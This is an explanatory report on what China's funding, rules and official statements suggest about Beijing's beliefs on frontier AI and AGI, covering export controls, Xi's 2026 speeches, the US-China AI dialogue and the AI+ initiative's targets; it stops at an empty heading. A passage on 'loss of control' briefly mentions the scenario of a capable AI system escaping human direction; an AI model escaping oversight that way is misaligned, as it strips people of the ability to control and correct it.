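# What China's conduct toward frontier AI suggests about Beijing's beliefs

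## What would each belief lead a government to do?

The Chinese government treats artificial intelligence as a national priority. Officials have seldom said plainly how they expect it to affect the balance of power between states, so analysts try to infer this from what the state funds, permits and forbids. They disagree, partly because this conduct can be read in more than one way.

The evidence on openness is mixed. Anyone in the world can download a strong Chinese model, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, restated China's commitment to open-source AI in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, took this to mean that China was not yet ready to abandon open source. Chinese lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's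 *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But two months earlier, anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* said that government agencies now required some founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad.

In October 2026 a single proposal combined both impulses. The commerce and science ministries drafted rules that would require a licence to export the core technology of China's most capable models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the same draft promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI.

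### Weights, compute and AGI

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and handles customers' requests on its own servers, whereas anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and adapt them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that open weights do not necessarily bring access to the training data or unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model. The training code usually stays private too. This makes the travel rules somewhat less strange, since engineers know much of what a download leaves out.

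Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a rough proxy for the model's capability. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP as of October 2026, a fifth of the compute threshold in the draft export rules. Training a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable in the world at a given date, takes a great many advanced chips, and China has fewer of them than the United States.

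Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either this or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks instead of one. Many arguments about Chinese intentions depend on which sense an official meant.

### The decisive view

On the decisive view, whoever first has the most capable AI gains a large and lasting advantage in national power. The best argument for this view is that AI systems could learn to do AI research. The leading country's models would then help design their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Progress would compound, and a lead of a few months would grow where it would normally shrink. A country far enough ahead might then turn its lead into military power that no rival could counter. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson,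 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made roughly this argument about China. Bessent's version is that a China with superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and hold the United States in permanent subservience.

Sheehan doubts it, and he reports that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept. Whether the view is true matters less here than whether Chinese leaders hold it. If they did, they ought to be alarmed. Rinehart (2025) reports in *China's AI Strategy* that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University told a Washington panel in 2025 that if he were Xi and heard what the American labs were predicting, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". Krejsa asked why the race had not already done more to destabilise relations between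 the two countries. The panel largely left the question unanswered, but one possible answer is that Xi does not believe the labs.

Wanting AGI is a weaker commitment than holding the decisive view. In an early 2025 debate over whether China was racing to AGI, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, defined the slang term "AGI-pilled" as convinced that AI surpassing people in essentially every cognitive domain is possible, and likely within years rather than decades. The decisive view adds that arriving first brings an advantage latecomers cannot erase. A government could accept the first claim and reject the second. It could also expect AGI to grow slowly out of ordinary use. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds Chinese researchers drawn to an "embodied" route, in which machines reach human-level intelligence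 by acting in the physical world and learning from the results. For someone who thinks that way, putting robots into factories is AGI research. So a Chinese plan with AGI in its title is not enough to show a belief in a winner-take-all contest.

### The infrastructure view and Ding's theory

The infrastructure view holds that AI, like electricity, adds to national power mainly by spreading through the economy over years. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, says the Chinese government holds this view. He told AFP that Beijing sees AI as a general-purpose technology and "not a 'god-in-a-box'" (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*). He compared it to electricity or the automobile, hugely useful and ultimately manageable through regulation.

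Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers the fullest theory behind this view. He told The Wire China that a general-purpose technology can be continually improved, has uses almost everywhere, and yields its full benefits only after other technologies and sectors have adapted to it. That adaptation causes long delays. Electricity was valuable early on for lighting, but the largest productivity gains came much later, when factories electrified.

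Ding divides technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical application) and diffusion (its spread among users). He grants that the innovation phase may determine who profits from a new drug. But he thinks diffusion always matters most for a general-purpose technology, because national productivity rises only when ordinary firms across the country change how they work.

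In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding tests the claim on three industrial revolutions. On his account, Britain rose between 1760 and 1840 as cheap iron spread and made early mechanisation possible. The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914, even though Britain and Germany led it in chemical innovation, because American manufacturers adopted interchangeable parts with unusual intensity in sewing machines, bicycles and other products. According to Ding, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, the industries usually credited with America's rise. His third case is Japan, which did not overtake the United States. From the 1960s, Japanese firms captured commanding shares of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and many Americans expected Japan's economy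 to overtake theirs. But Japanese businesses lagged well behind American ones in adopting computers, and Japan never sustained the productivity growth it needed.

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that great powers rise by dominating new industries. In this theory, a country invents something, exports it at monopoly prices for a short while, and reinvests the profits. This gives a government a reason to want to be first even if it doesn't hold the decisive view. A government that accepts the theory will spend heavily on research and talk about winning, but will still expect rivals to catch up.

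Ding places China's leaders in this camp. He says they have studied the industrial revolutions and drawn the wrong lesson, focusing on innovation when they should be increasing the number of people able to put AI to work. He notes that the government has hit its targets for research spending far more reliably than its targets for education. On the indicators he gathered, China ranked around the world's top ten for innovation capacity and in the forties for diffusion capacity. It had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, against 159 in the United States. These judgements predate the AI+ initiative, the State Council's programme of August 2025 to bring AI into most of the economy, government and daily life, and Ding might judge differently now. They are still a reason not to assume that China's leaders have adopted diffusion theory just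 because it suits China's circumstances.

Someone who holds the decisive view can reply that steam engines did not design better steam engines, and that computers took decades to spread partly because people had to work out what to do with them. If AI can design better AI and work out how to use it, the long delay on which Ding's theory depends might shrink a great deal. The theory's defenders can answer that factories, hospitals and tax offices would still have to change, and that this would take time even with clever software. The three cases don't settle the matter, because none of those technologies could take part in its own research.

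### Who acts for "Beijing"

"Beijing" is shorthand for several bodies with different jobs, and an act by one of them need not express the beliefs of the others.

- The Party leadership, meaning Xi and the Politburo, sets the general direction, often through study sessions such as the one on AI in April 2025.
- The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into national programmes, including the AI plan of 2017 and the AI+ initiative.
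- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning agency. It also led the security review that undid Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.
- The industry ministry (MIIT) promotes large models in manufacturing and funds research projects.
- The commerce and science ministries keep the export catalogue, the list of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts.
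- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, licenses chatbots before the public may use them and publishes a framework on AI safety.
- Provinces and cities run programmes of their own. Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI initiatives, and so has Beijing, in this instance the municipal government.

The security services also have a say in policy. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). A security minister might well hold that view whatever the planning agency thought.

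Private firms' statements about AGI are good evidence of their own aims, but not necessarily of the state's beliefs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI his company's ultimate goal. When ChinaTalk described DeepSeek in 2025, the company was funded by its parent, High-Flyer, and had no outside investors, so its ambitions at that date were not evidence of where the state was investing either.

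### What counts as evidence

An act is evidence of a government's belief only to the extent that one belief makes it more likely than the other does. This can be measured as the chance that a government with the decisive view would do it, divided by the chance that a government with the infrastructure view would. If the ratio is close to one, the act is essentially no evidence of either belief, however dramatic it looks. A ratio above one favours the decisive view and a ratio below one favours the infrastructure view, more strongly the further it is from one.

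Many dramatic acts are about equally likely under either belief. Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi. ChinaTalk's Believer sees this as serious state recognition. The Skeptic replies that the two leaders meet many technology companies every year, and that the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware firms such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. A government with either belief would have invited Liang. Licensing is a better test. Baidu had a first version of its Ernie chatbot ready in March 2023 but waited months for the CAC to finish its rules and grant a licence. A government that thought months might decide the contest would find that delay hard to accept, so the episode favours the infrastructure view, at least as a description of what officials believed in 2023.

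A government's inaction is harder to interpret than its actions, because it may have lacked the means to act. In early 2025, no Chinese company had built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The Believer blames American export controls, while the Skeptic says China had enough chips in total but let them scatter across small sites. We can infer much about Beijing's beliefs from the missing cluster only if the Skeptic is right.

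The table gives the conduct that each belief would recommend to a government that acted consistently and had the means.

| Conduct | Decisive view | Infrastructure view |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of weights | Keep the best weights at home and guard them as state secrets | Let firms publish weights, because free models win users |
| Concentration of compute | Pull scarce chips into a few very large training clusters | Spread chips across regions and industries, largely to run models that already exist |
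| Chip purchases | Buy as many advanced foreign chips as sellers will supply, now | Give up some foreign chips to secure a market for domestic ones |
| Control of staff | Supervise closely the few people who can build the best models | Let engineers move and teach, with ordinary precautions against leaks |
| Spending | Stake a very large sum on frontier training, at the expense of other programmes | Divide the money among chips, data, robots, skills and applications |
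| Military control | Put the leading labs under military or security direction | Leave the labs in private hands and buy what the armed forces need |
| Adoption policy | Treat everyday use as secondary and reserve compute for training | Set adoption targets, subsidise users and train ordinary engineers |

Some rows separate the beliefs much better than others. Total spending hardly does, because either belief justifies large sums, so it is more useful to look at what the money buys. Control of staff is weak evidence because Chinese authorities have for years restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, as The Straits Times notes, so the practice is older than any belief about AGI. Chip purchases and the secrecy of weights should be more revealing, since in both cases a government that held the decisive view would do something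 that one holding the infrastructure view would avoid.

The middle column also describes a government that expects the contest soon. A government that expected it in twenty years could sensibly build a chip industry first, and for much of that time it would act like a government in the right-hand column.

### How analysts read the record

The most common reading is that Beijing puts diffusion first, wanting AI at work throughout the economy and regarding AGI as distant or secondary. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argued this in May 2025. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, in The Wire China, go further and say that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI, since most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and its top leaders have not made it a national target. ChinaTalk judged that its Skeptic had the stronger case, but warned that the picture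 could change. Sheehan's view largely fits this reading. He thinks Chinese leaders now care far more about AI than about any other technology, but value it for what it does for other industries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from 2026, describes the same emphasis on adoption and traces it partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips. The emphasis is poor evidence of Beijing's beliefs to the extent that the shortage explains it.

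A smaller group thinks AGI is central to Beijing's strategy. The main statement of this view, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), presents AGI as a top-priority Party project and the AI+ initiative as part of it. The essay also treats frontier research and diffusion as inseparable, so it rejects the view that Beijing has chosen diffusion instead of AGI. Its argument relies heavily on reading 通用人工智能 in the stronger sense.

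The remaining view is that China is doing both at once, or has not decided. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, argue that China leads the United States in spreading AI through society and has not played down its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. They say this pursuit includes work on brain-inspired and embodied systems as well as large language models.

Opinion has shifted somewhat since most of these pieces appeared. Derek Thompson interviewed specialists for two weeks in September 2026 and found that the old certainty that China was not "AGI-pilled" was weakening. But his evidence mostly concerns companies and researchers: a leaked transcript of Liang's remarks to investors, and a growing number of Chinese papers on AI that governs its own improvement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier for taking Chinese ambitions for AGI so seriously,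 is also talking about firms. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, even the most ambitious of them would be some way short of the decisive view.

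## What do Chinese leaders and official documents say about AGI?

Chinese leaders rarely use the term AGI in public. The State Council's 2017 AI plan includes it in a research topic, and the Politburo used it in 2023. Xi did not use it in his fullest public speech on AI, in July 2026. So most of the dispute over official wording is about what other phrases imply and how much weight each text deserves.

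The texts differ a lot in authority. A Five-Year Plan ranks highest, because the Party leadership sets its direction and the legislature approves it, but it covers the entire economy. State Council plans and Opinions (意见) have more practical force on a single subject, since ministries and provinces write their own programmes to carry them out. At a Politburo study session, experts lecture the leadership, Xi makes some remarks, and Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary. The remarks seldom order anything specific, but *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) notes that people throughout the system cite them in regulatory fights and grant applications. Party newspapers rank lower and are useful mainly because their articles often clarify what a phrase from a high-level meeting meant, as ChinaTalk points out.

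### From the 2017 plan to the AI+ Opinions

The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. One of its research topics is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which the Jamestown Foundation translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Jamestown takes this to show that generalizable intelligence was a core target from the start. The same Jamestown essay says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, but the research topic it quotes contains that term. Listing a topic in mathematical theory is much less than setting a national goal, and the plan also had more ordinary targets, such as a core AI industry worth 400 billion yuan by 2025.

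In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. He urged scientists to venture into AI's 无人区 ("uncharted zones") and called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. In Jamestown's English version he also calls it a resource for "leapfrog development". The Chinese text printed alongside adds 产业优化升级、生产力整体跃升 (the upgrading of industry and a general leap in productivity). With those words included, the sentence fits either belief about equally well.

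In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, a Politburo meeting stressed the development of 通用人工智能 (AGI) and the importance of an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term before. This is probably the best textual evidence that the leadership wants AGI. In a ChinaTalk dialogue between two invented debaters, the Believer argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, because it was all anyone was talking about that spring. The Skeptic cites a *People's Daily* article from a couple of months later, whose author referred to the meeting, distinguished specialised AI from 通用人工智能, and used the second term in its looser sense, for a technology still in its "early stages".

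The Skeptic has the stronger argument here. The newspaper article shows which sense of the term the Party's own press gave its readers, and the industry ministry's response supports the same reading. The ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, so it seems to have regarded AGI as one promising technology among several.

Xi returned to AI at a study session in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Jamestown emphasizes one phrase from the session, 占领先机、赢得优势, which it translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive", a word that would have brought Xi close to stating the decisive view. 先机 is the opportunity that goes to whoever moves early. Elsewhere in the same essay, Jamestown translates the phrase more closely as "gaining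 the upper hand and securing an advantage". Xi evidently wants China to be early, but so would anyone who accepts leading-sector theory. At the same session he called for companies to lead a merger of AI research with industrial innovation, and for AI to help upgrade traditional industries.

Jamestown's reading of a June 2025 industry ministry meeting has a similar problem. The ministry told its units to plan 通用大模型和行业专用大模型, general-purpose large models and industry-specific ones. The essay presents the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered the core of industrial strategy, but 通用 here is just the opposite of 专用 ("specialised"), the contrast the *People's Daily* had explained two years earlier.

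The State Council's AI+ Opinions of August 2025 are the most grandiose of these texts. They promise a revolutionary leap in productive forces (生产力革命性跃迁) and deep changes in the relations of production, which is about the largest claim a Marxist can make for a technology. Jamestown concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But "applied AGI" is Jamestown's own term. The passages it quotes are about agents (智能体), intelligent terminals, scientific foundation models and "AI-native enterprises", and none of them contains the Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能).

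### Is AGI central to the strategy?

Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategy at Nankai University, made the opposite case at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, he said that readers of the AI+ document "cannot find any words talking about AGI". He added that this reflected the government's greater emphasis on adoption, not a failure to understand AGI's importance. Gong was not answering Jamestown, and he had some reason to play down talk of a race because he was speaking to investors and executives on a panel about the programme's economic promise. Still, his claim about the text fits the passages that Jamestown quotes. His qualification also leaves room for Jamestown's view, since a document can omit a goal that the government holds.

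Jamestown's better evidence comes from lower levels of government. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new research centre, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which is AGI in the strong sense or close to it. The city's 2023 measures refer to 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("exploring new paths toward AGI"), including brain-inspired and embodied systems. ChinaTalk's Skeptic replies that the fine print of such local policies is mostly about healthcare, government services, urban management and self-driving cars. Local governments also use the term broadly. A Shanghai notice of April 2025 divides AGI into subfields that include spatial, scientific and group intelligence.

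Some state-funded researchers are explicitly working towards human-level AI. Jamestown is also right that outsiders misrepresent the central texts when they quote only the passages on adoption. But to conclude from Jamestown's quotations that AGI is a top priority of the Party, one has to read "general-purpose" as "human-level" and "early" as "decisive".

### Xi's speeches of July 2026

The legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Xi describes the plan in terms of economic growth. Speaking in Shanghai on 17 July, he said the plan had begun and offered the world "immense opportunities", then turned to the AI+ initiative, core "smart economy" industries worth at least 1 trillion yuan, and intelligent manufacturing.

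That speech, his keynote at the World AI Conference, is unusually valuable because all of it is public. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's forum that Xi's most substantive earlier remarks on AI came at Politburo study sessions, which outsiders know only from summaries. Early in the speech, Xi listed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, the usual examples of general-purpose technologies. He called it a "new engine of world economic growth" and wanted "all sectors and businesses" to benefit. He also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", but the official English text never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

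On its face, this is a nearly textbook version of the infrastructure view. However, Sheehan describes much of the speech as a pitch to developing countries and the international business community. Those listeners want to hear about growth and sharing, and Xi would probably have talked about both whatever he believed.

The warnings in Xi's July speeches are harder to explain as salesmanship. Addressing the country's scientists on 8 July, he was upbeat overall but spoke of an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China judges in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) that his tone had shifted from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Nine days later in Shanghai he went further, saying near the end of his speech that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Just before this, he quoted an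 old saying about the wise adapting to change. Sheehan takes the saying to mean that China will keep its current approach only as long as circumstances stay the same, though he admits that he may be over-reading it.

Arcesati thinks this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control (失控) as a risk of AI in particular. Xi had raised it at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but when discussing future technologies in general.

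### What "control" means

Chinese officials use "control" to mean several different things. According to Sheehan, 可控 ("controllable"), a common term in Chinese AI policy, referred vaguely in the 2010s to China having sovereign control over the chips and software its AI depends on. Xi still used it this way at the April 2025 study session, when he asked for 自主可控 ("autonomous and controllable") hardware and software. Since the early 2020s, some documents have also referred explicitly to humans losing control of AI. In a third, industrial use, loss of control means that an automated factory system goes wrong. Sheehan therefore warns against assuming that Xi's 失控 ("loss of control") refers to the scenario that worries AI safety researchers, in which a very capable system escapes human direction altogether.

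Xi was less ambiguous when he said in the same speech that AI must remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Sheehan identifies this as the standard phrase for humanity's control over AI as a whole. He believes it first appeared in 2021, in a set of ethical norms from an expert committee under the science ministry. Xi endorsed it in his Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, and officials have repeated it since. The official English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps this phrase but omits the newer sentence about loss of control.

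Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Sheehan thinks this pairing became prominent through the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025. The framework counts flawed algorithms and poor training data as inherent risks. Secondary risks arise when people misuse the technology, and the framework acknowledges that the results could be catastrophic. A third version followed in September 2026. Officials can narrow such broad language when they turn it into rules. Xi called for "emergency response systems", for example, but China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI mainly covered the content a model might produce, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering.

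Specialists disagree about how worried the leadership is. Arcesati sees no clear sign that it shares the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people want. She cites an essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal a day before the Shanghai speech, which suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She says officials could treat the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but can't now that the models are near the frontier. She leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic, since talking about safety also helps China's claim to global leadership.

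ChinaTalk's Believer would count all this as evidence, arguing that nobody fears catastrophe from AI without first believing that AI will be transformative. That is partly right, since someone who saw AI only as a better kind of electricity would have little reason to ask how to get along with it. But an official can worry about today's software agents without expecting anything like superintelligence. Fearing a loss of control is also different from believing that building AGI first would be decisive. If Xi thought the most advanced systems might escape human control, being first to build one would seem less attractive.

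### "Super intelligence" and the November meeting

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*. The Chinese list of outcomes called it 中美人工智能对话, the China-US AI dialogue. Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked about the difference, did not adopt the American term but said that China respected the choice and that the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology developed.

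Beijing's preference for the name "artificial intelligence" over Trump's "super intelligence" doesn't show what it expects from AI, including whether it believes in superintelligence. Trump uses his term for the whole field, including customer-service chatbots, so it isn't a claim about how capable the technology is. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) told Chinese viewers that he objects to the word "artificial" because it suggests something fake. On 29 September he ordered the US government to rename the field.

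The same programme contains the most alarming language from any official Chinese outlet in this period. State television said that AI's threat was comparable in several respects to that of nuclear weapons (可与核武器相提并论), and that some considered it an even harder problem. This came straight after a passage on the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI, so it was partly a criticism of the United States. Xi's wording in Washington was much milder. He said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and manage it well (发展好、管控好).

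Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the day of the meeting, Trump told NBC that both men favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). The next day he went further, announcing "joint guardrails" and saying that Xi liked the term "super intelligence" as well, but he did not say what the guardrails would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

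Bessent was more specific in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, describing an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. This would extend a November 2024 understanding, in which the two countries' leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks includes the new agreement.

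The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions, and it refers only to "artificial intelligence". Beijing's public record of the meeting therefore repeats the 2021 formula. Xi may have agreed to more at the meeting, but the only evidence is the word of American officials who wanted to show results.

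### When words cost little

Xi can praise openness or warn of runaway machines without committing any resources, and governments choose their public words partly for effect. A government that held the decisive view would have a motive to hide it, since alarming Washington could bring tighter chip controls. ChinaTalk's Believer makes this argument when the Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". It is just as easy to exaggerate AI's importance. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" and that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI. Gao also runs a large AI laboratory, and laboratory heads tend to consider their own field strategically vital.

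Xi's silence about AGI in front of foreign guests is very weak evidence against the decisive view, because he would have kept quiet whether or not he held it. The State Council's silence in the AI+ Opinions is somewhat better evidence. Leaders could run a small secret project without publishing anything about it, but to turn the whole system towards AGI they would need officials in every ministry and province to prioritize it. Those officials take their direction largely from documents like the Opinions.

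New wording is also more informative than old wording. Officials copy "always under human control" from one text to the next, so its appearance in Shenzhen meant little. Xi's mention of loss of control departed from the usual wording, in a speech his staff would have weighed closely. It most likely reflects some real concern, though outsiders can't tell which kind of control he meant.

A few official statements set targets that officials can later be judged against. The AI+ Opinions, for example, set adoption rates for 2027 and 2030. But none of the central texts that Jamestown quotes gives a date by which China should have AGI.

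## What does the AI+ initiative commit the state to?

The AI+ initiative gives every Chinese ministry and province the same direction and dates, but no budget. The State Council dated its Opinions on the initiative 21 August 2025 and published them five days later. Ministries and cities have since written their own plans, which contain most of the commitments an outsider could check.

### The targets

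The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets goals for three dates:

- By 2027, China will "take the lead" in integrating AI broadly and deeply with six key fields. Take-up of new-generation smart devices and AI agents will exceed 70%. The core industries of the "intelligent economy" will be growing rapidly, AI will have a much larger role in public governance, and the system for open cooperation on AI will have improved.
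- By 2030, take-up of the same devices and agents will exceed 90%. AI will be "comprehensively empowering high-quality development", and the intelligent economy will be a major source of growth whose benefits people share.
- By 2035, China will have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", in support of basically achieving socialist modernization.

The Party had already chosen 2035 as its date for basic modernization, so the last goal isn't a forecast of when AI will mature.

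The two percentages in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) are targets for 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, "the take-up rate of new-generation smart devices, agents and other applications". 普及率, also the usual Chinese word for internet penetration, describes how widely people or organisations use something, not what share of output depends on it. Press accounts often present the percentages as shares of the whole economy, as does the headline of Singer's *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025).

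The State Council lists the devices elsewhere in the same document: connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables. China Electronics News (2025) explained the 70% figure with a similar list. If this reading is right, China could meet much of the target as people replace their old phones and cars, even if no factory or hospital changes how it works.

The text doesn't specify whether the 70% refers to households, firms, devices sold or devices in use. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan says he asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the figures covered the six fields or the entire economy. Their answers varied, and most added that the text wasn't clear. He considers the targets close to impossible to hit, and thinks nobody could measure them even if the wording were clear. The United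 States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, also found no guidance on measurement.

In 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies introduced national standards for grading and testing how intelligent an AI device is, according to China Electronics News. The standards could settle which phones count as smart, but they don't supply the missing denominator.

### What the plan covers

The six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Each comes with a long list of things to encourage. Under science, the State Council wants large scientific models, shared datasets and new research methods for philosophy. Industry includes farms and services as well as factories. Consumption mostly means new devices and services for people to buy, while livelihoods covers work, schooling, medical diagnosis and elderly care. Governance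 includes city maintenance, disaster warning, public security and control of the internet. Under global cooperation, China promises to help developing countries build up their own AI.

Sheehan suspects that science comes first because China's leaders agree with the many specialists who think AI will matter most there. He isn't sure the plan can speed up progress in that area. A signal from the leadership could help a lot if a modest shortage of computing power or university rules are holding scientists back, but it would do little about the limits of the technology.

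Eight further clauses cover needs common to all the fields, such as models, data, compute and skilled people. They include brief support for frontier research, in which the State Council backs new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. In the same clause as the clusters, it also asks for computing power that is cheap and available to everyone. Sheehan notes that the document contains relatively little about the frontier.

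In one sentence, the State Council tells officials to assess AI's risks to employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. Sheehan knew of no higher-level Chinese document that addressed unemployment from AI directly. He connects the sentence with protests in Wuhan, where taxi and ride-hailing drivers objected to Baidu's robotaxis, and with rumours that the NDRC was growing worried. The instruction gives mayors, who are under orders to spread the technology quickly, a reason to go slowly where AI would put many people out of work.

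### How such a plan works

A State Council plan of this kind mostly doesn't specify who must do what, under what authority and with how much money, as an American law would. Sheehan calls the process "call-and-response", in which the leadership announces that a technology is a priority and everyone below responds with whatever they can manage. Officials who do something visible can expect better performance marks and faster promotion, while firms and investors rush in expecting subsidies and customers.

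The 2017 AI plan shows how varied the responses to such a plan can be. A police bureau in Beijing's Changping district spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracked people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a venture fund. An engineering university in Shandong opened a research centre for medical and marine AI. Sheehan thinks many such projects were wasteful, but that together they sped up the industry's development. He concedes that officials sometimes use these plans to claim credit for what was happening anyway.

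The NDRC drafted the AI+ document and coordinates the work. The State Council promises more fiscal support and "patient capital" (money from investors who will wait years for a return), and says it will use government procurement, but it gives no sums. It also asks for rules that tolerate failed experiments with AI, which would give officials a little less to fear if they try something and fail. Sheehan thinks this kind of political cover could matter even where there is no money.

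Officials can be judged on results only if those results can be measured. In its *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the Chongqing Municipal Government promised take-up of smart devices and agents above 70% by 2026 and above 80% by 2027, well ahead of the national schedule. Seven months later, its *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set a target of 90% for 2030 but left the column for the 2025 level blank. Chongqing had therefore promised to pass 70% within about a year without publishing its starting level.

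The later plan also shows which targets Chongqing takes most seriously. Chinese planners distinguish 预期性 ("anticipated") targets, which they hope to reach, from 约束性 ("binding") ones, which the government commits to meeting. Only two of the plan's thirteen targets are binding. One caps the share of illegal information in training data at 5%, and the other requires at least 90% of model output to pass content checks. The targets for adoption, computing power and industry size are all anticipated.

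### Manufacturing, from the centre to Shanghai

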